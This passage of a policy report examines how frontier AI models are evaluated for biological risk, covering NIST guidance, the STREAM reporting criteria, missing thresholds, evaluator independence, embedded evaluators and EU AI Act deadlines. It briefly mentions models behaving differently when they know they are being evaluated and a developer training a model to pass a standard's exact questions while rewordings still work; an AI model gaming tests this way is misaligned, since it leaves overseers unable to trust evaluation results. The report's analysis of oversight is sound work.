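The state laws also provide for federal rules that do not pre-empt them. California and New York can let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's rule. Illinois would accept a federal regime in place of its entire act, but only if that regime also required independent audits at least as strict as those in the act.

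## What technical standards specify, and what they leave open

US state laws require developers to publish their approach to biological risk, and the EU requires tests that reflect the state of the art. To comply, a company still has to decide how many novices to recruit for a test, how to score their work, and which results should cause concern. Technical standards could settle these questions, but so far they address some much better than others.

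Suppose Larch, a hypothetical developer, tests whether its new model helps novices recover a harmless virus in a laboratory. Four kinds of document that people call "standards" could apply to this trial.

| Kind of document | What it specifies | Example from Larch's trial | Coverage by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management standard | How an organisation runs its risk process | A named executive reviews the result before release | Well developed, but general |
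| Measurement standard | How to build, run and score a test | Graders don't know which novices had the model | Drafts, mostly for question sets |
| Reporting standard | What the developer discloses | The report gives the success rate in each group | Detailed for question sets, preliminary for human trials |
| Threshold | How much capability is too much | Larch adds safeguards if the model triples the success rate | No agreed figure |

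Larch could have a sound review process, run a careful trial and report it in full, and still find no agreement on whether a doubled success rate is acceptable.

### NIST's guidance on biological misuse

NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, has written unusually specific guidance on biological tests. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) sets seven voluntary objectives for developers, from anticipating misuse before training to disclosing how they manage it. A 16-page appendix applies these objectives to chemical and biological weapons.

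Under the appendix, Larch would begin with the attackers it is worried about, such as a lone novice, a scientist with a doctorate or an organised violent group. It would then ask which barriers its model could lower, whether technical, such as experiments that keep failing, or operational, such as getting equipment. NIST also includes motivation, because a model that makes a complex process look manageable might encourage someone to try. Larch would focus on scenarios where the harm would be severe and the model would add a lot to what the attacker could already do.

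The developer would then choose its tests. NIST considers laboratory work that closely matches real misuse to be the most reliable evidence, but recommends safe substitutes, such as a harmless virus with similar technical characteristics. The developer can start with cheaper tests and pay for more precise ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive.

NIST's advice on human trials is specific enough to show weaknesses in published work. It recommends that trials compressing weeks of work into hours narrow the task or allow more time, and suggests comparing novices with and without the model. Reflection's influenza trial gave novices only five hours and had no internet-only group. NIST also suggests looking closely at the best performers, since a few people may pose a significant risk even when the average improvement is small. For Reflection, this would mean studying the one participant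 who far outscored the rest.

Some of NIST's advice is weaker, such as its suggestion that a developer can save money by comparing its model with one that others have already tested in a laboratory. In NIST's example, model A has given people enough help with making a virus to cause concern. Model B scores significantly lower on troubleshooting questions, so its developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. But B could still be dangerous even if it is less helpful than A. The comparison would be much safer if the laboratory tests had found A harmless.

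The appendix covers only part of what biosecurity specialists asked for. Commenting on the first draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) asked NIST to prioritise high-consequence biological risks and to cover specialised biological AI models. The second draft gives biology much more space but concentrates on general models that act as assistants. NIST calls specialised models an important potential source of risk but sets them aside because they typically need other measurement methods.

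According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, consultation on the second draft opened on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the executive order that had asked for such guidance. The consultation closed in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. The revocation did not oblige NIST to stop, because it had also cited other legal grounds for the work.

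### Benchmarks, statistics and agents

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of AI 800-2, the next document in the series, on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft is narrower than the previous document and covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The guidance would apply to a virology question set but not to a laboratory trial. CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

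NIST's AI 800-3 uses results from 22 models on three general benchmarks to demonstrate a statistical method that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method could help officials judge whether a two-point gap between models on a virology test was real or due to chance.

The international network of AI institutes has also published best practices (NAAIMES, 2026), but they do not cover how to build an evaluation, interpret its results or attack a model's safeguards, which are among the hardest parts of evaluation in biology. The document is more useful to two governments that want to run an existing test the same way.

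Other recent work at NIST has little to do with biology. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that a new programme tests models on data that developers have not seen, which would prevent leaked questions, but that it will start with models that interpret images. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the definition of these incidents excludes actions directed by an "adversarial source". The definition would therefore not cover a model that followed a terrorist's request for help with a virus.

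### International and European standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It covers matters such as who is responsible for risks and how the organisation audits itself. An outside body can certify that a company complies. A certificate could show that Larch had a process for reviewing biological risks, but not that its virology questions were good.

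ISO and IEC also write standards on testing AI. NIST has proposed a general framework that would fit with these standards and help practitioners design suitable tests for a particular system. It released an outline in 2025 and asked for comments by 12 September to use in the first full draft. The framework might help Larch justify choosing a laboratory trial over a question set, but it is meant for all kinds of AI, so it is unlikely to specify how to run that trial.

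In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the bodies missed. The delay is a serious problem for companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The requested standards cover subjects including risk management, data quality and human oversight for these systems. The request does not extend to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so finishing the work would not give the AI Office a standard for biological tests. For now, providers of general-purpose models can use the Code of Practice.

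### STREAM and the reporting of biological tests

Researchers outside the formal standards bodies, including some at METR and SecureBio, wrote the most detailed document on disclosure, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). It sets out what a developer should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks.

The group started from a checklist that one member, Luca Righetti, had written for reports on CBRN tests. Three lead authors each developed it separately, and the group then merged their drafts and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people graded two recent model reports against a near-final version, and this exercise showed where that version's wording was unclear.

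The group tried to write questions that a company could not answer with a vague assurance. In STREAM, it asks about the experience of the people who wrote the test questions and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how the company developed its test. The group also wanted to limit extra work for safety teams, and it changed or dropped criteria that experts considered too sensitive.

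The final version has 28 criteria on six subjects.

| Subject | Criteria | Examples of what a report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The attacker and type of weapon in question, and which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the ability |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
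| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, its safeguards, and the prompts and tools it had |
| Model's performance | 3 | The average or best score, the margin of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | The human experts' qualifications, scores and working conditions, or the reason for having no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results, and any notable disagreement |

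Only 20 of these criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, because six concern grading open answers and two concern tests without a human baseline. Each criterion is worth one point, or half a point if the report gives only the minimum information. A company gets credit only for information in the model report itself, not for details in someone else's paper about the benchmark, which is sensible because the company may have run the test differently.

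The criteria on interpretation would be particularly useful in disputes about thresholds. McCaslin and colleagues want a developer to state which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this beforehand with a credible outsider. For Mythos 5, such a registration would have helped readers tell whether Anthropic already knew its results when it reworded the CB-2 threshold.

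STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a poor test. It also doesn't fully cover red-teaming or human trials. For human trials, McCaslin and colleagues provide preliminary guidance, based partly on interviews with people who had run them. Many interviewees were very doubtful that planning an attack on paper was a good proxy for a real threat. Reflection's influenza trial was an exercise of this kind.

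The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has published papers on biological evaluation methods and information hazards, in addition to its paper on thresholds. STREAM draws on all of this work. The papers give companies a common vocabulary, but none requires the forum's members to run a particular test or accept a particular limit.

### What a full report would still not settle

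OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows why such detail matters. One of the biological tests was based on ProtocolQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. OpenAI made the questions open-ended, which it said made the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but point out that outsiders cannot understand the change unless the company documents it well.

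The format can change a score considerably. Suppose a model knows the answers to 47% of the questions and guesses the rest. With four options per question, it would get about a quarter of its guesses right and score about 60%. On an open-ended version, where guessing rarely works, the same model would score about 47%. A reader comparing the two scores might wrongly conclude that the model had become less capable. The open-ended score also couldn't be compared fairly with human scores on the multiple-choice version, because people can guess too.

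To meet STREAM's criteria, OpenAI would have to explain the change and describe the new marking scheme. If a language model marked the answers, OpenAI would have to name it and say whether anyone had checked its marks against those of human experts or another automated grader. These details matter because automated graders sometimes favour models from their own family, which could have affected Reflection's World-Class Biology results.

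Even if OpenAI supplied all of this, a reader could not repeat the test without the same version of o3, which might never have been public. The reader also could not confirm that the testers had tried hard enough to get the model's best possible score. Testing a version without safeguards does not guarantee that score. In OpenAI's report on the earlier o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the training used to make the model more compliant may have reduced its ability.

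A reader also could not tell whether OpenAI had run a more alarming test and left it out. Under STREAM, a report should include other important evidence, but a grader cannot deduct marks for omitting a result they do not know about. Even complete reporting of a question set cannot establish whether the model would help a novice in the laboratory.

### Reporting results without helping an attacker

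Under STREAM, a developer can withhold hazardous details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government testing institute. The developer must confirm this in its report and include a statement from that party. It can also publish a sample question with the dangerous parts removed. In the paper's invented example, the redactions hide the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see the length of the answer and that the question is about average in difficulty.

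In AI 800-1, NIST similarly suggests publishing the general method, the types of attacker considered and how the company chose its experts, while restricting detailed scenarios, newly discovered routes to a weapon and risk estimates for particular scenarios. It also warns that several harmless facts may be dangerous together, so a company cannot judge each detail separately.

The usefulness of an outside statement depends on the access behind it. If UK AISI confirmed that the withheld tests were thorough, readers would need to know whether it had used a version of the model without safeguards or only read the company's files. They would also need to know whether its agreement with the company allowed it to publish an unfavourable view. Developers may also struggle to get a public statement from CAISI while it publishes no assessments.

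### How a voluntary document gains force

The clearest way to specify what the AI Act requires of biological evaluations is a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that comply with it are legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. A harmonised standard for biological evaluations could therefore give "state of the art" in Article 55 a much more definite meaning, but none exists at present.

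A government can also use its spending to encourage developers to follow a standard. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI models during procurement. GSA could refuse to buy from a developer that did not publish its biological tests in STREAM's format. The agreement does not itself impose this condition, and officials choosing an office assistant may care more about its accuracy. A developer and an outside evaluator can also agree by contract to follow a standard such as AEF-1, though usually only they can enforce the contract.

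State law could make a voluntary standard written by researchers enforceable against any company that adopts it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their frameworks. If Larch promised in its framework to follow STREAM, it would have to keep that promise or publish a change to the framework. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could check whether it had done so.

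If victims of an attack sued a developer, a court might also use published guidance to judge whether the company had taken reasonable care. A final standard that most companies followed would probably carry more weight than NIST's unfinished draft. A company that followed the standard could still lose, particularly if its own staff had warned that the test was inadequate.

### Why there is no agreed threshold

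In AI 800-1, NIST leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. An appendix describes how organisations combine safeguards to reach "risk levels acceptable to the organization", and elsewhere NIST recommends that they weigh costs and benefits.

One reason is scientific. Chan and colleagues note that developers and policymakers have not set clear, consistently applied boundaries around the most dangerous capabilities. They also warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory trials. They want evaluators to measure separately how well people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. A model might help a lot with planning and very little with physical work, so anyone setting a single limit would first have to decide how much each ability matters.

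Even a good measurement standard can depend on a threshold it does not set. NIST advises researchers to recruit enough people for an uplift study to rule out a concerning effect. After their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, and the 95% interval for the pooled estimate included a doubling of success but not a tripling. Whether the trial was large enough depends on whether a doubling is concerning, which NIST does not specify.

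The other reason is political. Virologists can estimate how much a model helps someone grow a virus, but their expertise does not settle how much extra risk the public should accept in return for faster medical research. NIST cannot impose an answer on companies through voluntary guidance. A legislature could set a limit or authorize a regulator to set one, but either would need measurements reliable enough to apply the limit fairly.

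### Waiting for better science, or setting interim standards

There are good reasons to wait. NIST describes the methods for evaluating capabilities and safeguards as immature. Reflection's comparison of open-weight models showed that a danger threshold set at expert performance on laboratory questions would already be obsolete. Detailed rules can also encourage companies to do well on the specified test instead of reducing the risk. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Similarly, a developer could train a model to refuse the exact questions in a standard, but users could still get answers by rewording them.

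However, companies are already releasing models and making decisions based on these imperfect tests. Waiting leaves the choice of evidence to each developer. It also slows the science, because researchers cannot easily learn from tests whose methods they do not know. McCaslin and colleagues compare STREAM with CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials. Doctors did not have to agree on which treatments worked before requiring researchers to report how many patients took part.

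Interim standards are therefore easiest to justify for reporting. A developer can state how many questions it used, who graded the answers and whether the model refused, whatever scientists later decide about the test's value. Minimum rules for measurement also seem reasonable for preventing obvious mistakes, such as claiming to have measured a model's uplift beyond internet access without a comparison group that had only the internet.

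An interim threshold would be safer as a trigger for more testing than as a limit on release. In one of STREAM's hypothetical examples, a score below 60% on an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, while a higher score calls for further tests. A standards body could adopt a rule like this for a year at a time and replace the test when most new models exceed the threshold. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to pay for a more realistic study, but would not have to treat the score as proof that the model was dangerous.

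## Who is able to check: evaluators, accreditation and capacity

No public body yet accredits organisations to test AI models for biological risk. A developer that wants an outside evaluation, or a government that receives the results, has to judge for itself whether the evaluator is competent and independent. Other industries have long had a system for vetting evaluators, and the EU's AI Act uses it for some AI products but not for frontier models.

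### How other industries check the checkers

Conformity assessment often starts with the manufacturer. A European toymaker that follows the relevant standards can usually test its own toys, sign a declaration that they comply with the law, and attach the CE mark. If the declaration is false, the authorities can hold the company responsible.

A fault in an insulin pump could kill the user, so self-assessment is not enough and the manufacturer must hire an outside body. This body examines the design files and quality controls and issues a certificate if they meet the requirements. Hospitals need some assurance that the body is competent and that it would refuse a certificate when the requirements are not met, even though the manufacturer is paying it.

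Accreditation provides that assurance. A national accreditation body watches the assessor's staff at work, examines their qualifications and records, and checks for conflicts of interest. Testing laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. A laboratory that repeatedly gets these tests wrong, for example by failing to detect lead in a water sample, will struggle to stay accredited.

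A notified body is an outside assessor that an EU member state has approved to carry out the checks set out in a particular law and has reported, or "notified", to the Commission. Each approval is limited in scope, so a body approved to certify insulin pumps cannot certify lifts without separate approval.

### Why frontier models fall outside this system

The AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. Under Article 43, a company that sells recruitment software assesses its own product. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, and AI inside a medical device goes through the checks that already apply to the device. Even for self-assessment, a guide from Standard Intelligence advises companies to use assessors who took no direct part in developing the system.

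General-purpose models come under a separate chapter of the Act, Articles 51 to 56, which requires no conformity assessment before release and gives notified bodies no role. The AI Office supervises these models instead. The European Commission's 2025 tender notice for outside help with this work, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, cited the EU's own enforcement powers under Articles 89, 92 and 93.

A notified body might still assess a product that contains a frontier model. If a medical supplier built Larch's model into diagnostic software, the notified body would check whether the software made safe diagnoses. It would have no reason to ask whether the same model could help a novice grow a virus. The Act provides no accredited route to a certificate for a biological evaluation.

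### What a competent evaluator needs

Biological evaluation usually takes a team, because even a good virologist may not know how to get the best performance from a model, and a good machine-learning engineer may not notice that a laboratory protocol would fail. The table lists what the team needs and what an official could ask to see.

| Requirement | Why it matters | Evidence an official could ask for |
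|---|---|---|
| Virology and biosecurity expertise | To tell a workable plan from a plausible one | Recent laboratory experience with similar methods |
| Machine-learning skill | To bring out the model's full ability and notice refusals or leaked questions | Scores that another competent team could not easily beat |
| Secure handling | To keep dangerous questions and answers from leaking | An outside security review |
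| Security clearances, for some tests | To compare a model's advice with classified knowledge | Confirmation from the government |
| Laboratory space, for some tests | To see whether people can carry out the advice | Biosafety approval and trained supervisors |
| Deep access to the model | To test it without safeguards | The access terms, including anything the developer refused |
| Independence | To report results the developer dislikes | Sources of income, shareholdings and other contracts |

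A team can hire experts but can't buy deep access to a model, so a highly skilled team with a few days and the production version may learn less than an average team with a month and a helpful-only model.

Independence is also hard to arrange, because the organisations with the most experience gained much of it by working with developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out sensible criteria, but the company itself decides who meets them. Under these criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. They should also understand how tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves differently because it is being evaluated.

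### Who tests for biology now

Public evidence suggests that the group of evaluators is small. RAND researches uplift, developers hire specialists for red-teaming, and the organisations below test models or run studies. Most of the figures cover all of an organisation's work, so they overstate the capacity available for biology.

| Organisation | Work on biology | Public figures on capacity |
|---|---|---|
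| SecureBio | Tests models before release and builds tests for governments | 18 days from first access to final report on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Active Site | Ran the largest public laboratory trial | 153 participants over eight weeks |
| UK AISI | Tests abilities and safeguards | About 100 staff for all subjects |
| CAISI | Lists biosecurity among its core subjects | About $15 million in 2026 for all subjects |
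| AI Office | Supervises developers and buys in tests | 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before August 2026 |

SecureBio is involved at almost every stage. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI and is reviewing part of a risk report for Anthropic. It also wrote BioTIER, the test that Meta uses in its example of a release standard. In February 2026, it announced that it would develop biological evaluations for the European Commission, its second major government contract of this kind after one from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026).

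Using the same tests makes results easier to compare, and an organisation that sees many models can spot a trend. But if SecureBio's tests don't cover a route to a weapon, several developers and two governments could all miss it. An official who receives matching results from a developer and an outside evaluator should ask whether both used the same questions.

Outside evaluators can run some checks without developers' permission. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of models from ten developers, using 542 prompts written by specialists. Most models' scores hardly changed between 6 October and 5 November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology prompts to about 57% in early November. That change probably helped legitimate researchers, though a system card written at launch could not have included it. Such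 monitoring is a fairly cheap way to watch safeguards after release, but it cannot measure what a model would do without them.

### The AI Office's search for evaluators

The AI Office has been gathering evaluators for two years. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations took part in a workshop the Office held in December 2024, and that workshop led to a Network of Evaluators. Participants at another workshop the following spring peer-reviewed evaluations of AI models (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*).

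On 15 July 2026 the office held a workshop with experts from 19 organisations, and it proposed a system for scoring external evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, an evaluator should have subject expertise and evaluation skills, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants mostly liked the proposal but asked the office to clarify parts of it, including how to score financial and managerial independence. The office says its views may change as the field develops.

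A score would make it harder to misuse the Code of Practice's exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. If Larch rejected an organisation with a high score, the AI Office could ask why. But the scoring system is still a proposal, and a high score would not guarantee that a particular biological test was sound.

The proposal also does not cover everyone who might examine a model. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the June invitation to the workshop, excludes the requirements for the office's scientific panel and for experts the office appoints to test models under Article 92. Both groups face separate rules. Panel candidates, for instance, had to declare that they neither worked for an AI provider nor had a contract with one. An equally strict rule for every evaluation organisation would make developers' influence less likely, but might also exclude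 much of the existing expertise in biology.

The EU AI Office is meanwhile buying technical help. In July 2025 it opened a €9 million tender with six lots, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). One lot covers CBRN risks. An equal split would give that lot €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year for three years, though the lots differ in scope and may differ in value. That sum might pay for a handful of specialists, but it would cover little of the cost if the office wanted to run its own laboratory trial.

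FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors that specialise in threat modelling, CBRN threats and evaluation engineering. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the group will red-team models, develop risk scenarios, tests and thresholds, and brief the Commission on new developments.

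The tender calls for tests private to the Commission, which would make it harder for developers to train models on the questions. It also calls for thresholds, which the existing standards lack. The AI Office could use the thresholds to decide which models to examine more closely, though they would not bind developers by themselves.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies signed the White House accord later that month, but their earlier pledges went further than the accord's general promise of outside audits.

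Within a week, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for a team led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to red-team models and test safeguards, among other work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Spread evenly, that is at least $400 million a year combined, hundreds of times the likely annual value of the EU's CBRN lot, although the companies have not said how much will go to biology.

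Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It would therefore fail the test proposed in an open letter by a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. But a large consultancy can recruit and train people much faster than a small non-profit, so a strict independence rule would slow the growth of evaluation capacity.

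The companies and evaluators then argued over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

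On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction. Customer data remains off limits, so METR could not use it to study how real users try to obtain dangerous biological advice.

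Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators and has put METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio's task is to review the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider wider access and publication rights afterwards. A trial period is understandable, but for now the biological specialists have the least freedom to contradict the company publicly.

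In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports. Whichever account is right, staff who fear dismissal may tell evaluators less.

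On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they are to assess whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's systems would detect models that did not. None of the announced assessments covers biological capabilities. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra was a separate arrangement.

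Critics said the programme fell short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

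Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the four are credible choices but agrees that the terms do not meet the pledge. He quotes a condition that bars Apollo Research from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. Suppose a Larch virologist told an evaluator, under the same terms, that the company had stopped a trial after alarming early results. If Larch declined to confirm this and the evaluator could not find the data, the evaluator could publish only that Larch had declined and how this limited the evaluator's conclusions.

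### Does biology need embedded evaluators?

The argument for embedding evaluators comes mainly from fears about losing control of AI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, so a test of the final version comes too late. This applies less to biology, where the greatest concern is usually that many outsiders will gain access to a capable model. A good test of the final version without its safeguards can measure the relevant ability.

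Embedding evaluators at the company would still help. Those who saw earlier versions of the model could start slow studies sooner. They could also find out whether the company ran a biological test and left it out of the system card, which they could not learn from the model alone. The most useful arrangement for biology may therefore combine access to the company's test records with a few weeks of intensive work on the model, which would not require a permanently embedded virologist.

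The AI Office may soon take a position on embedded evaluation. On 27 November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on the subject. The office wants advice on which risks the method suits, how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish and on what grounds a developer may redact their findings. It also asks whether evaluators should have public grades and whether a regulator should award them. It has not proposed to make embedding compulsory.

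### A rough estimate of supply and demand

The number of evaluators needed depends on how many models need checking and how thorough each check is. In the following estimate, the time needed is based on real projects, but several other numbers are guesses.

If eight of the twelve developers with published frontier safety policies each release three models a year that need a biological evaluation, there would be 24 models to test each year. If 20 of UK AISI's roughly 100 staff work on biology, and CAISI, SecureBio, RAND and smaller groups have another 30 suitable people between them, these 50 people would provide 2,200 evaluator-weeks by working 44 weeks a year. If half of that time goes to designing tests, research and advising officials, 1,100 evaluator-weeks would remain for testing models.

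The short test in the table follows the timetable of SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, with an assumed team of four. The deep assessment uses the figures in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo is studying alignment, so a deep biological assessment might need more or less time.

| | Short test | Deep assessment |
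|---|---|---|
| Team | 4 people | 6 people |
| Time | 2.5 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Evaluator-weeks per model | 10 | 102 |
| Evaluator-weeks for 24 models | 240 | 2,448 |
| Share of the 1,100 available | 22% | 223% |

On these assumptions, there are enough specialists to give all 24 models a short test, even if three bodies each tested every model, but only enough to assess about ten in depth. Doubling the number of specialists would still leave a small shortfall for in-depth assessments.

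A mixed system looks feasible. One deep assessment a year for each of the eight developers would take 816 evaluator-weeks, and short tests of the other 16 models would take 160, for a total of 976 out of the 1,100 available. This suggests that a regulator should choose carefully which models get the deep assessments, for instance those whose scores rise sharply on shorter tests.

Capacity is probably tighter in practice. Several companies may release models in the same month, and evaluators cannot save unused weeks for busy periods. Companies and evaluators have discussed a rule that would stop anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Government staff with clearances are also not free to work for whoever needs them. A laboratory trial would add recruitment, supervision and bench time.

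AI could do some of the work, but evaluators have already found limits to this. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. In biology, an agent could sort thousands of a model's answers for review, but a specialist would still need to read the dangerous ones and check a sample of those the agent marked harmless.

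### Ways to expand capacity

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded US research centres check the government's cyber assessments, and this plan could extend to biology. These centres do long-term research for a government sponsor under agreements that restrict outside work. The federation names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and part of MITRE, and notes that they already have technical staff and secure facilities. But it chose them for their experience in AI and cybersecurity, and for biology the government would need centres with virologists and suitable laboratories. Because the centres would depend on the government, they would protect findings from commercial pressure better than from political pressure.

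SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes requiring an independent biological evaluation of any model that the US government buys or deploys. It also proposes some protection from lawsuits for developers who submit models for testing and address the risks found. The purchasing rule is easier to defend, because a government can set conditions for its own suppliers. SecureBio would probably gain business from both proposals, which is a reason to look closely at the details but does not make the proposals wrong.

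Liability protection could persuade a reluctant developer to accept testing, because without it an alarming result might help a victim's lawsuit. But a developer could earn the protection with an easy test or a superficial fix, leaving victims of an attack with less chance of compensation. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, and by withdrawing the protection if the developer hid evidence or ignored a serious finding.

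More public money would help, but who chooses the evaluator matters as much as who pays. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Developers could pay into a common fund, which an independent board could use to assign evaluators to models. The industry would bear much the same cost, but an evaluator would no longer risk losing its next contract by displeasing the company it had just assessed. Developers could reasonably expect a say on security and conflicts of interest, but they should not be able to veto an evaluator simply because they dislike it.

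Accreditation would make competent evaluators easier to identify, but it would not create more of them in the short term. Virginia is studying a voluntary system in which expert bodies would check AI systems and give those that pass a seal of approval, and California has already legislated for certified verifiers. If an accreditor set its requirements too high, only a few established organisations might qualify, which could create a bottleneck, but requirements that were too low could let developers deflect scrutiny with a certificate that meant little.

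Accreditors also need a standard to apply, and none yet exists for most biological tests. They could begin with proficiency tests like those used for laboratories. An organiser could measure a biological ability or a safeguard flaw in a model, then give the same model to several teams. Officials would learn which teams could find the known ability or flaw, even before anyone had agreed how much uplift is too much.

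## How legal deadlines compare with model releases

A public body can lack a biological test result because the law requiring it does not yet apply, or because the result is not due until after people have started using the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. The EU is phasing in its rules for such models over two years.

### When the EU rules start to apply

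Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not investigate them, order corrective measures or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). During that year the AI Office planned to help providers comply, particularly those that had signed the Code of Practice.

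Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any models that were on the EU market before August 2025, according to EUbusiness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, whose system cards came out late, qualify for this grace period if they were on sale in the EU before August 2025. Companies replace their models every few months, so some of these models may be out of use before the deadline. The risk is fairly small, though, because newer and usually more capable models get no grace period.

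Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed a different part of the Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Neither set of rules requires anyone to test a frontier model's biological abilities.

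The EU gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise companies. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to meet the requirements.

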